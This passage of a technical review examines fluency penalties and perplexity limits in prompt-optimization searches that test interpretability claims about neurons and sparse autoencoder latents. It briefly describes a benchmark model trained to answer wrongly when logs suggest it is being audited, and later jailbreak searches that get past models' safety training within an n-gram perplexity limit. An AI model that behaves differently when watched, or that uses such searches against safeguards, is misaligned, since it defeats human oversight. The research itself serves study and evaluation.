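B scores higher than A only if λ is below 1, and higher than C only if λ is above 4. No λ satisfies both conditions, so a penalized search returns A or C whatever the value of λ. A search with a hard limit of 4.5 on cross-entropy would return B, which would refute a claim that activation stays below 1.5 on texts within that limit. A researcher using the penalty sees only A, which is consistent with the claim, and C, which is outside its scope. The researcher therefore wrongly concludes that the claim has survived the test.

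On a graph of activation against cross-entropy, maximizing the penalized score means lowering a straight line of slope λ until it touches the first point. The line can touch only points on the outer edge of the set, so it misses B, which sits in a dent. *ParetoChat* (2026), which describes software for problems with several goals, calls such points unsupported and notes that weighted sums can miss them whenever the options are discrete, as prompts are. Even small, ordinary sets of options can have such dents. In *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026) constructed a dataset of seven points on which one of the best available trade-offs is not optimal for any λ.

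Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, raise a further objection to fixed penalties in neural network training that also applies here. A limit sets a level that anyone can check, whereas a penalty sets only how much weight a quantity gets in the objective, and the resulting level depends on the problem. A mechanism claim can therefore be scoped to "texts with perplexity below 100" but not to "texts found with λ at 2". The same λ would also be much weaker on a neuron whose activations were ten times larger.

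A hard perplexity limit is difficult to impose from the first round, though. Twelve random tokens are far above any sensible limit, as are nearly all of their one-token variants, so the limit alone can't guide the search. Ramirez and colleagues recommend methods that raise the penalty while a solution violates the limit and lower it once the solution complies. This found the right answer in a small example where every fixed penalty fails, but only with a suitably damped update rule. It may work less well with token swaps, since they developed it for continuous parameters. A simpler remedy is to search with penalties, save every variant the model scores, and apply the limit to the saved list afterwards.

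The nine frontiers that Thompson and colleagues print, three for next-token predictions and six for neurons, seem to contain only prompts that some penalty would select. In all nine, each step to a less fluent prompt gains less per unit of cross-entropy than the step before. A complete list of the best trade-offs among tens of thousands of variants would very probably include exceptions to this pattern, so the printed lists are likely to omit prompts that a hard limit would have selected.

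### The perplexity of twelve-token texts

Thompson and colleagues compared their prompts with equally long slices of the Pile. The cross-entropy of those slices averages 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1, so each additional standard deviation multiplies perplexity by 3.

| Position among Pile slices | Cross-entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below the mean | 2.6 | 13 |
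| Mean | 3.7 | 40 |
| One standard deviation above | 4.8 | 122 |
| Two standard deviations above | 5.9 | 365 |

They treated prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, or a perplexity below about 400, as reasonably within the distribution. This limit would exclude few real slices. If cross-entropy is roughly normally distributed, lowering the perplexity limit to 100 would exclude about 21 percent of real slices, and lowering it to 75 would exclude about 29 percent. Later researchers have set limits more systematically, using a large corpus.

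A prompt can also fall within this distribution without being a sentence. The Pile contains code, web pages and lists, and a slice can start or end anywhere, so some fragments that look odd in isolation are ordinary by this measure.

### The verdict on "dog" under two limits

In one set of runs, Thompson and colleagues targeted an output rather than a neuron. They searched for prompts that make "dog" the next token and rejected any prompt containing the letters "dog", because without this rule the search often just repeated the word. The score was the logit of "dog" minus the highest logit of any other token. A logit is the raw number a model assigns to a token before converting the numbers to probabilities, so a positive score means that "dog" is the most likely next token.

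This search can test the claim that no prompt without the word "dog" makes "dog" the most likely next token. The table shows the first six of the seven prompts on the printed frontier. The last column, calculated from the listed values, gives the penalties at which each prompt beats all the others.

| Prompt | Perplexity | Score | Winning penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a | 72 | −1.58 | above 10.9 |
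| animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your | 91 | 0.97 | 5.1 to 10.9 |
| animaux can range from those that can quickly rile your | 94 | 1.13 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| canine not running is shown by 1. >The | 208 | 3.24 | 0.71 to 2.7 |
| canine not running and shown by 1. >The | 341 | 3.59 | 0.33 to 0.71 |
| canine not running="{{ shown standing1. > The | 6,718 | 4.57 | 0.05 to 0.33 |

With a perplexity limit of 75, only the first prompt qualifies. After this prompt, another token is about five times as likely as "dog", so the prompt does not refute the claim. With a limit of 100, the next two prompts also qualify, and both refute the claim. After "startle your", "dog" is 2.6 times as likely as the next most likely token. The first two prompts differ only in the change from "a" to "your", which raises perplexity by about a quarter.

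A researcher who used only λ = 0.1 would have ended up with the prompt at perplexity 6,718 and might have concluded that the claim fails only on gibberish. With λ = 10, the selected prompt is far more readable, with a perplexity of 91.

For a limit between these two, the list doesn't show whether the claim is refuted. A prompt with a perplexity of 88 and a score of 0.2 would refute the claim under a limit of 90, but no penalty would select it, because one of the first two prompts would always rank higher. This problem affects only perplexities from about 83 to 91. A refuting prompt below 83 would be selected under some penalty, if the search found it.

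That proviso matters because these lists come from only two runs per target word. A person could probably refute the claim quickly with something like "The beagle is a small breed of". If that text has a perplexity below 75, the claim is false under the lower limit too, and EPO missed the counterexample. The machine-made prompts are also less convincing to a human reader than their perplexity suggests, since the best ones begin with the French word for "animals".

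For some other neurons, the highest activation found depends just as sharply on the perplexity limit. In a single run on one neuron in layer 7, the highest activation below a perplexity of 100 was 0.22, but a prompt at 112 reached 1.98. The limit of 100 mattered much less for a neuron in layer 17, where the best prompt within it reached 3.03, compared with 3.62 for the best prompt at any perplexity. A result at one limit is therefore hard to interpret without results at nearby limits.

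### Neuron L10.N5

Thompson and colleagues studied one neuron, L10.N5 (neuron 5 in layer 10), in more depth. It reacts strongly to phrases that introduce examples. Across sixty runs, each run's best activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5, which corresponds to a perplexity of 148, the range was 0 to 8.6, so a single run could have found a fairly readable prompt that activated the neuron strongly, or none that activated it at all.

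The prompts they print include ordinary phrases, misspellings and several phrases stacked together. The table gives the relevant part of eight of them.

| Phrase in the prompt | Activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| so for example | 7.34 | 32 |
| ex. if | 6.29 | 33 |
| (ie example, if | 6.71 | 45 |
| Exsample | 5.04 | 49 |
| use the percent (so if | 6.52 | 141 |
| For exampl, | 8.06 | 944 |
| for EX'd example | 8.85 | 1,408 |
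| used number (so for example | 10.13 | 2,165 |

The neuron also responded to "exmaple" and to the Spanish "ejemplo". A researcher would have to scan a lot of text to come across such misspellings by chance, but the search found them without any instruction to look for typos.

In a post about the paper, Thompson and colleagues report that the neuron responds very strongly to "f. example", "f.ex." and "i.e", and even more strongly to "example f.ie.", which the model has probably never seen. Such stacked phrases led them to suggest that the neuron checks for several phrases separately and adds up the results. If so, the response to a gibberish phrase is evidence of how the neuron handles ordinary ones. But the printed prompts are weak evidence for this explanation, because their other words differ too. The prompt with "example f.ie." reached 7.43, barely more than the 7.34 of a readable prompt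 ending in "so for example". Another prompt ending in "so for example" reached 10.13, so the words before the phrase matter a lot. Four of the fourteen printed prompts, including the two strongest, contain "percent", "percentage" or a percent sign, so the neuron may also respond to something about quantities. Removing one phrase at a time while keeping the rest of the prompt fixed would test both ideas.

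EPO also found prompts that activated the neuron more strongly than any text in a 500-million-token sample of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of about 4, or a perplexity of 55, these prompts scored 1 to 1.5 units higher than the sample's 64 top-activating slices. If "ordinary text" means text with low perplexity, an estimate of the neuron's maximum on such text based only on the dataset would have been too low.

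This advantage may not be general. In another experiment, Thompson and colleagues chose 50 random directions in the model's activations at each of seven layers and looked for prompts that pushed the activations along them. With no limit on cross-entropy, EPO did better than a scan of 100 million tokens of real text. Among prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the scan did slightly better. For claims about ordinary text, searching a large corpus can therefore work about as well as using an optimizer. It is also more practical for studying many neurons, because one scan covers all of them, while EPO needs a new run for each.

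The prompt "ex. if" refutes the claim that L10.N5 responds only to the exact words "for example". Its perplexity is 33, lower than that of the average slice of the Pile. The broader claim that only phrases introducing examples activate the neuron also fails, because Thompson and colleagues report that many other prompts raise its activation to about 5. However, they don't list those prompts or their perplexities, so the broader claim might still hold under a strict enough perplexity limit.

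The surviving claim is that activations above 5 almost always come from example-related phrases. A perplexity limit barely affects it, because both readable and unreadable prompts that activate the neuron above 5 mostly contain such phrases. However, Thompson and colleagues chose the threshold after seeing the results, and they count "so if" and "i.e." as example-related, although "i.e." means "that is". If the list of phrases can grow after each search, hardly any prompt could refute the claim. A fair test would fix both the list and the threshold before searching again. "Almost always" also describes only the prompts that EPO returned, which are not a random sample of text.

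The search tested whether prompts that strongly activate the neuron contain "for example", which is only half of what people usually mean by "this neuron responds to examples". It discarded low-scoring prompts, so it could not find sentences that contain the phrase but leave the neuron inactive. Finding those would require a search that keeps the phrase in place and minimizes the activation.

For some neurons, there is no claim worth testing at any threshold. Even at its highest activations, L3.N1000, a neuron in layer 3, responded to a mixture of words such as "nodal" and "subsystem", numbered list items and the word "depending". For this neuron too, EPO found inputs with higher activations than any example in the dataset, but Thompson and colleagues could not work out what the neuron's triggers had in common.

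## Fluency penalties on sparse autoencoder latents in Gemma 2 2B

Researchers train sparse autoencoders partly to avoid units like L3.N1000, whose triggers have nothing obvious in common. If a latent responds to only one kind of text, a prompt that activates it strongly should show what that kind is, and a fluency penalty might make the prompt easier to read. Cardoso and colleagues tested such a penalty on latents in Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B and found no clear benefit. *ContextBench*, a benchmark that includes latents from the same model, requires fluency by counting only prompts whose cross-entropy falls within a set range.

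### How ADAPT searches

Cardoso and colleagues built their method, ADAPT, by changing GCG in three places. The first change is that ADAPT gets its starting text from a beam search, which grows many texts in parallel, instead of using random tokens. The search begins with 5,000 single tokens, repeatedly extends the surviving texts with tokens to which the model assigns high probability, and keeps the texts that activate the latent most. ADAPT measures activation at the last token. If it added tokens only at the end, then for a latent that responds only to "foo", each new token would have to be "foo", and the search would end with "foo foo foo". ADAPT therefore also inserts tokens in the middle.

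The main search then runs for 25 rounds on prompts of about ten tokens. In each round, the program either makes GCG's gradient-guided swap or replaces a token with one that the model predicts at that position, with equal probability. The prompts belong to three groups, each with two guaranteed places in the population, so near copies of one successful prompt can't fill every place.

The last change delays the fluency penalty. In round i, a prompt t with activation f(t) and cross-entropy H(t) scores

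$$f(t) - \lambda_i \cdot \max\big(0,\ H(t) - \tau\big), \qquad \lambda_i = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{1 + e^{-s(i - i_{\text{mid}})}}$$

Text with a cross-entropy below the threshold τ receives no penalty. The penalty's weight λ_i starts low, reaches half its maximum in round i_mid, and then levels off near its maximum, which was 3 in the tests. The parameter s sets how steeply the weight rises. This schedule lets the search find a prompt that activates the latent before it has to make the prompt readable. At the end, the program returns the prompt with the highest activation, regardless of fluency, so the penalty affects only which prompts survive until then.

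### Results on 486 latents

The test covered 81 latents in each of six layers, from layer 3 to layer 25 of 26. Cardoso and colleagues chose latents that vary in how often they activate, how many different tokens activate them, and whether they activate on one token or across a passage. For each latent, they compared the optimized prompt with the 15 strongest examples from a text corpus. The activation ratio is the latent's activation on the prompt divided by its activation on the strongest example, so a ratio above 1 means the prompt activated the latent more strongly than every example did.

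In all six layers, ADAPT's average ratio was about equal to or higher than every other method's. The table shows how often each method reached a higher activation than another on the same latent. BEAST is a plain beam search that only appends tokens.

| Method | Beats GCG | Beats BEAST | Beats EPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 70.4% | 84.0% | 78.6% |
| GCG | – | 56.4% | 63.2% |
| BEAST | 43.6% | – | 50.2% |

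GCG, which doesn't reward fluency, beat EPO, which does, on 63.2 percent of latents. This doesn't show that the fluency penalty caused the difference, because the searches also differed in other ways. GCG optimized six prompts independently and reported the best, while EPO's six slots tend to fill with variants of a single prompt. EPO also scored at most about 9,600 variants per run, an eighth of the number in Thompson and colleagues' runs.

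### The effect of a penalty on GCG

In a cleaner test, Cardoso and colleagues changed only the penalty. They added a constant fluency penalty to GCG, with λ at 0.3, 1, 3 or 9, and ran it on 50 latents from the last three of the six layers. They favored latents that plain GCG had activated far less than the strongest dataset example did. Heavier penalties lowered activation across the whole set, although the favored latents should have benefited most if a penalty keeps the search from getting stuck in gibberish.

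Activation could be lower under a penalty for two reasons. Either no fluent text activates the latent as strongly as the best gibberish does, which would be a property of the latent, or such text exists and the search failed to find it. The dataset examples can help distinguish the two. If a penalized search returns a prompt with an activation of 20, but a newspaper sentence with a lower cross-entropy reaches 50, the search must have failed, because the sentence is better on both terms of the objective. Search failure probably accounts for much of the result, since GCG fell short of real text on many of the 50 latents even without a penalty.

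This check needs examples of the same length as the prompts, because some latents depend on more than ten tokens of context. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) cut latents' own examples to the activating token and ten tokens on either side, and found that many latents stopped responding to them.

A large λ makes the local optima of a penalized search harder to escape. Replacing a token of probability 0.25 with one of probability 0.0001 raises the cross-entropy of a ten-token prompt by 0.78, even if the later tokens remain equally likely. With λ at 9, the swap has to raise activation by more than 7 to improve the penalized objective. The search therefore rejects a swap that gains 3, even if that swap would allow a second one to gain 40.

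Ordinary text seems to help as a starting point. In another experiment on the same 50 latents, GCG did better in 62 percent of cases when it started from a text written by a language model than when it started from random tokens. This comparison used only one text of each kind, and the researchers chose those two because they had given the best and worst results earlier. But it fits ADAPT's success, since ADAPT builds its first prompts from likely tokens and later keeps proposing tokens that the model predicts. Making fluent text easy to reach may help a search more than penalizing every departure from it.

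A fluency penalty can also add words that have nothing to do with the latent. Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Prompt Optimization for SAE Feature Visualization*, applied a version of EPO to latents in GPT-2 Small and the first Gemma 2B. For one latent that depended only on the last few tokens before the point of activation, a heavier penalty was easy to impose, but the extra context it produced did not help them interpret the latent. The penalty also favored prompts that began with fragments such as "increa" and "secon", because the model assigned them high probability as first tokens. But fluency helped with a latent for "quite". The prompts that activated it most strongly mostly repeated that word, so the researchers showed more fluent ones instead.

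### What the raters could judge

Three people, including one of the paper's authors, then rated prompts for 60 latents, the same 50 plus ten for which optimized prompts had beaten every dataset example. For each latent, the raters saw the researchers' label, the strongest dataset examples, and three prompts in random order, one each from GCG, GCG with λ at 1, and ADAPT. A prompt scored 1 if it had no discernible pattern, 3 if the pattern was understandable only with the context, and 5 if it was obvious and matched the examples. The raters' agreement (Krippendorff's α) was 0.650, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

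The penalty made no significant difference to the ratings. GCG prompts that activated a latent more strongly tended to be easier to interpret (correlation 0.645), and most of those that activated it more strongly than the dataset examples were interpretable. ADAPT's prompts were rated significantly higher than those of both GCG versions. But ADAPT differs from GCG in its starting texts, mutations, prompt selection and penalty, so its higher ratings are not evidence for or against fluency.

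The penalty may have been too weak to matter, since a given λ has less effect when activations are large. Activations tend to be large in Gemma's late layers, where the 50 latents are. If the penalty barely changed the prompts, the ratings would have been similar whether or not fluency helps people understand a latent. Cardoso and colleagues don't report the perplexity of the rated prompts, and they didn't collect ratings for prompts with λ at 3 or 9.

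The raters also knew what to look for. In a separate demonstration, ADAPT searched for a prompt that would activate a latent for Marvel films and a latent for magnets at once, and the result included "Stark magnet first unveiled as the". A reader who knows both labels will recognize Tony Stark and a magnet, but a reader without them could think the words are about a product launch.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, used a stricter test for image models. Participants saw images that strongly or weakly activated a unit, but no label, and had to decide which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 82 percent of the time after seeing optimized images and 92 percent after seeing natural ones, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A similar test could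 directly measure whether fluency helps people predict what activates a latent. One group would see only gibberish prompts and another only fluent ones, and both would then predict which of two new sentences activates the latent.

The rating scale also has a drawback for testing labels. If a prompt strongly activates a latent through something the label doesn't mention, it is a counterexample, but the raters would probably have given it a 1 or a 2. The correlation between activation and rating therefore mostly means that strongly activating prompts tended to match the labels. The ten added latents probably increased the correlation, since the researchers chose them for their high activations. The result mildly supports the labels, because the strongest prompts rarely revealed a trigger that the labels had missed.

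### Whether a target inside the model fixes the mechanism

Cardoso and colleagues argue that fluency matters less when a search targets a latent than when it targets an output. A model can produce a chosen output through several mechanisms, and a fluency constraint may rule out some of the stranger ones. Targeting a latent already specifies where in the model the input has to act, so they see no need for an extra constraint.

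*ContextBench* supports the point about outputs. In one kind of task, a method rewrites a sentence in a short story to make a chosen word more likely to come next. EPO and GCG each inserted the chosen word itself into the sentence in eight of 20 sampled stories. In a story about a healthcare plan, the word was "rash", in the sense of "hasty". EPO made it more likely by evoking the skin condition instead, with a sentence that mentioned shingles, fever and headache.

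The benchmark also shows that optimizing a target inside the model can work much better than optimizing its output. The researchers trained a model to answer questions wrongly if a preceding system log suggested that someone was auditing it. When EPO optimized the model's output, it never found text resembling these logs. The researchers then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds a direction in the activations separating texts with such logs from texts without them. When EPO optimized that direction, its prompts came much closer to the logs and made the model answer wrongly nearly every time. Part of the improvement must come from the labeled examples used to train the probe.

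But choosing a latent as the target doesn't determine which earlier components activate it. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) studied this in Inception-V1, an image classifier. They optimized an image for each class, such as "cat", and compared the activations it caused in every layer with those caused by photographs. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for an optimized cat image were roughly as dissimilar to those for cat photographs as the activations for photographs of unrelated things were, and the similarity rose only in the last third. Although the target for each class was a single fixed unit, the optimized images mostly activated it through different processing in earlier layers than photographs did.

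This is only indirect evidence about latents, because the targets were the model's output units. To manipulate an intermediate layer of another image model, Geirhos and colleagues added components that stay inactive on natural images but respond to optimized ones. Optimizing an image for any of the layer's 512 units then produced nearly the same picture, while the model's accuracy on real images did not change. Ordinary training may never produce such a network, but the example shows that an input optimized for a unit inside a model does not necessarily reveal what that unit does on natural inputs.

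Cardoso and colleagues note that the directions of latents overlap, so text that activates one latent can slightly activate others, especially at low activations. Their argument is therefore more convincing for a prompt whose activation exceeds that of every dataset example than for one that reaches a tenth of the maximum. Geirhos and colleagues' layer-by-layer comparison would also work in Gemma, as a first check on whether optimized prompts and ordinary text activate a latent through the same path in the model.

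### Fluency as a requirement

*ContextBench* requires fluency on the grounds that fluent prompts should be more likely to occur in real use, harder to detect, and more revealing of the underlying mechanisms. The first reason matters if a claim covers only text that people would write. The third is an assumption, which the ratings of ADAPT's and GCG's prompts should have tested.

The benchmark has 715 tasks: 205 on latents (102 of them in Gemma 2 2B), 500 on stories and ten on models with hidden triggers. The researchers also developed two variants of EPO that periodically change several tokens at once. In EPO-Assist, GPT-4o proposes more natural versions of the current prompts every 50 rounds. Every 15 rounds, EPO-Inpainting freezes the quarter of tokens with the highest activations, along with some others chosen at random. LLaDA, a language model that can fill gaps using the words on both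 sides, then replaces the rest.

Only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9 count, which means a perplexity between about 20 and 8,100. This range was chosen to match human-written text, but the upper limit is so high that it would admit the prompt `canine not running="{{ shown standing1. > The` from Thompson and colleagues' search, which had a perplexity of 6,718 under Pythia-12B. The lower limit is meant to exclude repetition, but it also excludes some ordinary writing. About a quarter of twelve-token slices of the Pile would fall below it under Pythia-12B, if their cross-entropies are roughly normally distributed. Scores under Gemma would differ somewhat.

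Five people rated the fluency of 80 story sentences. Sentences with lower cross-entropy got higher ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.94. This is good evidence that cross-entropy tracks fluency in these stories, but it doesn't show that fluent prompts explain latents better.

On the Gemma latents, EPO-Inpainting reached a higher activation than plain EPO in 60 percent of cases (95 percent confidence interval 50.5 to 69.6). EPO-Assist did so in 57 percent, which is consistent with chance. Plain EPO beat the strongest corpus examples on about 95 percent of latents and beat GCG on 92.4 percent. The last figure seems to contradict Cardoso and colleagues' finding that GCG usually beat EPO, though the two comparisons differed in several ways.

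| | Cardoso and colleagues | *ContextBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts GCG optimizes at once | Six, independently | One |
| Prompts EPO optimizes at once | Six, in one population | Eight, in one population |
| Rounds | 50 | 150 |
| Prompt length in tokens | 10 for GCG, 8–15 for EPO | Up to 36 |
| Prompts that count | All | Cross-entropy from 3 to 9 |
| Latents on which GCG beats EPO | 63.2% | 6.3% |

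In each study, the winning method had a search advantage. Cardoso and colleagues gave GCG six independent attempts, while *ContextBench* gave EPO a population eight times as large as GCG's. The fluency range also hurt GCG, which produced an eligible prompt for only 80 of the 102 latents. But EPO's average activation was higher even when all prompts counted, at 3.33 times the strongest corpus example compared with 2.18 for GCG, so the fluency range wasn't the only reason GCG lost. These averages are less reliable than the win rates, since one corpus example scored 35 times the supposed maximum. To isolate the effect of fluency, a study would need to give both methods the same starting texts, prompt lengths and number of independent runs, and vary only λ.

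### Testing "this latent detects X"

The readable prompts in *ContextBench* exposed mistakes in some labels. The strongest corpus examples for one latent suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but EPO and its variants activated it more strongly with famous people from the past. Another latent, which had a misleading label on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogs latents, responded mostly to the number "1". The celebrity result refutes, for fluent text, the claim that the latent responds only to recent celebrities. A gibberish string containing a historical figure's name would not refute that claim, but it would suggest testing the name in a fluent sentence.

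A method that produces fairly weak activations may still refute a label, since a counterexample only has to exceed the tolerance. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, looked for latents that detect reasoning in several models, including newer Gemma models. They had Gemini 3 Pro guess which feature of the wording each latent responded to, then write text with this feature but no reasoning. One example, a complaint about a noisy coffee machine, opened with "Okay". A text counted as a false positive if the latent's activation on it was at least half its maximum on a set of reasoning texts.

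This test covered 248 latents that had not responded much to isolated trigger words, and was paired with a search for reasoning texts that left each latent almost inactive. None of the latents met the criteria for detecting reasoning. Gemini also made the final classification, so the count depends partly on its judgment, but anyone can check a single counterexample by running it through the model being studied. The method needed no gradients or fluency penalty because the language model wrote ordinary sentences from the start.

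"Detects X" also implies that the latent responds whenever X occurs. Tian and colleagues tested this on 1,347 latents in Gemma 2 2B that had scored at least 0.9 on an automated interpretability test. For each latent, they had a language model write ten new texts similar to those that had activated it. Of these latents, 82 responded to at most half of their new texts, and 23 to at most a fifth. In a blind check of a sample, human judges rated 79 percent of the texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 percent of the texts that did activate it. A label that correctly describes every strong activation of a latent can therefore still be wrong about when the latent is active.

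## A perplexity limit calibrated on real text

The researchers who searched for inputs to Pythia and Gemma measured fluency with a neural language model and had to judge for themselves which scores still counted as ordinary. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) replaced the neural model with counts of token pairs in one trillion tokens of text, and they took their limit from the scores of real text. They wanted to compare, on equal terms, searches that try to get past a model's safety training. The same kind of limit can also define the scope of a mechanism claim, and their results bear on the common explanation that gibberish works because it contains token pairs the model never saw in training.

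### Objections to a neural reference model

A text's perplexity depends on which neural model computes it. If each model under test scores its own inputs, a measure known as self-perplexity, then "texts with perplexity below 100" is a different set for Llama 2 than for Gemma, and two researchers who test the same claim on the two models are using different scopes. The scores are also hard to interpret, because a perplexity of 5,000 from a neural model doesn't show what is wrong with the text.

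An optimizer can also reach low perplexity without producing natural text. In *FLRT*, Thompson and Sklar (2024) found that theirs did so by repeating tokens and by finding nonsense that the model under test happened to rate as likely, so they penalized repetition and averaged the scores of several models. Such nonsense is a particular problem for tests of mechanism claims, because these tests search for inputs on which a model behaves strangely. If the same model's perplexity also determines which inputs count as natural, a strange input may pass only because the model assigns it too high a probability.

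Wang and colleagues found that repeating a whole passage also lowers its neural perplexity. A model that predicts each token only from the one before it gives the fourth copy of a passage the same score as the first, apart from the token pair where the copies meet.

An upper limit can't exclude text whose perplexity is suspiciously low. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) illustrates this with a toy model that has two tokens and repeats the previous one with probability 0.9. Its typical output has a perplexity of about 1.4. A string that never switches tokens has a perplexity of 1.1, and a string that switches every time has a perplexity of 10. Both are atypical, but an upper limit excludes only the second.

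### Counting token pairs

A pair of adjacent tokens is called a bigram. The bigram model estimates the probability of token w after token v from two counts:

$$P(w \mid v) = \frac{C(vw) + 1}{C(v) + V}$$

C(vw) is the number of times the pair occurs in the corpus, C(v) is the number of times v occurs, and V is the size of the vocabulary, here 32,000. Without the added 1, an unseen pair would have probability zero, and any text containing it would have infinite perplexity. Adding V to the denominator makes the probabilities of all tokens that could follow v sum to 1.

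Perplexity is the geometric mean of the inverses of these probabilities. Boreiko and colleagues computed it over windows of eight tokens, or seven pairs, moving the window along the text one token at a time. A text passes only if every window stays within the limit, so a short stretch of gibberish can't pass by being averaged with a long ordinary passage.

Suppose each word is one token, the window is four tokens, and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. If "the" occurs 49,968,000 times and "the cat" 24,999 times, add-one smoothing gives "cat" after "the" a probability of 25,000 / 50,000,000, or 1 in 2,000. If the probabilities are 1 in 200 for "sat" after "cat" and 1 in 5 for "down" after "sat", the perplexity of "the cat sat down" is the cube root of 2,000 × 200 × 5, or about 126.

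Replacing "down" with "iterator" creates a new pair. If "sat" occurs 1,968,000 times but never before "iterator", the pair's smoothed probability is 1 in 2,000,000, and the perplexity rises to about 9,300. "The cat iterator gravel" has two unseen pairs. If their probabilities are 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 8,000,000, its perplexity is about 252,000.

In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) warn that adding 1 to every count gives too much probability to unseen pairs. In a corpus of 9,332 sentences about restaurants, it reduced the probability of "food" after "Chinese" from 0.52 to 0.052. This matters much less with a trillion tokens. The average token in a vocabulary of 32,000 occurs about 31 million times, and adding 1 to every pair that starts with it raises its count by 32,000, or about 0.1 percent.

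The size of the corpus also makes a missing pair more informative. Jurafsky and Martin note that Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words, but his vocabulary allows 844 million pairs, so most sensible pairs are bound to be missing. A vocabulary of 32,000 allows about a billion pairs, and the corpus has roughly a thousand tokens for each of them, so a pair's absence is fairly good evidence that people rarely write it. The same vocabulary allows 33 trillion triples, so a model based on triples would again lack many that occur in ordinary text.

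### A limit of 38,276

Boreiko and colleagues set the limit at 38,276, which admits 99.9 percent of real text. Even a model that always assigned every token equal probability would give any text a perplexity of only 32,000. Jurafsky and Martin report a perplexity of 170 for *Wall Street Journal* text under a bigram model trained on the same newspaper, although perplexities are strictly comparable only when the vocabularies are identical. A limit that rejects only 0.1 percent of real text depends on the strangest examples, which probably include part numbers, lists of names and sudden changes of language.

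We can roughly estimate how much gibberish this limit allows by assuming that each ordinary pair in an eight-token window has a probability of 1 in 100 and that every unseen pair follows a token of average frequency.

| Unseen pairs, out of seven | Perplexity | Result at 38,276 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | Passes |
| 1 | 610 | Passes |
| 2 | 3,700 | Passes |
| 3 | 22,700 | Passes |
| 4 | 138,000 | Fails |

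Almost half the pairs in a window can therefore be absent from a trillion tokens of text. Repetitive text can also stay within the limit, even though the bigram model assigns no extra probability to repetition. If "late" follows "late" once in 20,000 times, a window of only "late" has a perplexity of 20,000.

A limit of 600 would exclude every window in the table with an unseen pair, but it would also exclude much real writing that contains a typo or an unfamiliar name. Whether a strict or lenient limit is better depends on what the researcher wants to show. With a lenient limit, a thorough search that finds no counterexample is good evidence that the claim holds across nearly all real text, but if the search finds one, the researcher still has to check whether the claim covers that kind of text. With a strict limit, a counterexample is more convincing, but failing to find one provides little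 evidence about unusual writing.

The 99.9 percent figure is also an average over whatever text the researchers used to set the limit. Jurafsky and Martin point out that bigram statistics differ greatly between genres and dialects, and give tweets in Nigerian Pidgin as an example. A limit set mainly on standard English might reject a large share of such tweets, so the search would hardly test the claim on them. Longer texts are also more likely to fail because they contain more windows. If each window had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, a 100-token text, which has 93 windows, would fail about 9 percent of the time.

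### Search results under the limit

Boreiko and colleagues adapted existing searches to look for texts within the limit, then measured how often each search got past the safety training of several models. The limit reduced the strongest search's average success rate only from 0.89 to 0.82. Adapted searches that swap individual tokens clearly outperformed methods that have a language model write fluent text. However, success rates against modern safety-trained models were lower than earlier papers had reported.

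The adaptation matters for interpreting these numbers. Running an unconstrained search and discarding every result above the limit would instead measure how often the search happens to stay within the limit when nothing encourages it to. If few results survived, a researcher might wrongly conclude that natural counterexamples are rare. Saving every candidate the search scores, which is possible with Thompson and colleagues' method, helps only if enough of them fall within the limit.

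The limit could matter more in tests of mechanism claims, even though the loss here is small. Very different texts can get past safety training, so a search that loses some of them can still find others. A claim about one latent may have far fewer counterexamples, and the limit could exclude all of them.

### Whether unseen pairs explain gibberish

Boreiko and colleagues found that the effective texts exploit infrequent bigrams. Some were absent from real text, and others were rare pairs typical of particular sources, such as Reddit or code. A simple explanation of why gibberish works would be that models behave unpredictably on bigrams missing from their training data.

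If gibberish succeeded only because of unseen pairs, its success rate should fall sharply when a search can no longer use them, but it fell only from 0.89 to 0.82. This is good evidence that gibberish doesn't need to consist mostly of unseen pairs. It's much weaker evidence that gibberish can succeed without any, because a window can contain three of them and still pass the perplexity limit.

Finding rare token pairs in the successful texts doesn't show that those pairs helped, because a search that draws tokens from the entire vocabulary will produce many rare pairs either way. A better test would compare how often rare pairs appear in successful and failed texts from the same search, or replace a rare pair with a common one and check whether the effect remains.

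Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled experiment on a simpler behavior in *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*. Many tokenizers build tokens out of bytes, and a Chinese or Hindi character takes up several bytes, so some tokens start or end in the middle of a character. They combined these incomplete tokens into pairs that formed whole characters and mixed writing systems, which the models had probably never seen. They asked five models to repeat each phrase, and recorded a failure only if a model got it wrong in all four versions of the request.

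For comparison, they made pairs of complete tokens that seemed to have had a similar amount of training. They also repeated the original test with the same phrases split at character boundaries, which removed the incomplete tokens. The table shows how often each model failed.

| Model | Incomplete tokens | Complete tokens | Original phrases, split at character boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 48% | 0% | 5% |
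| Exaone | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command-R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

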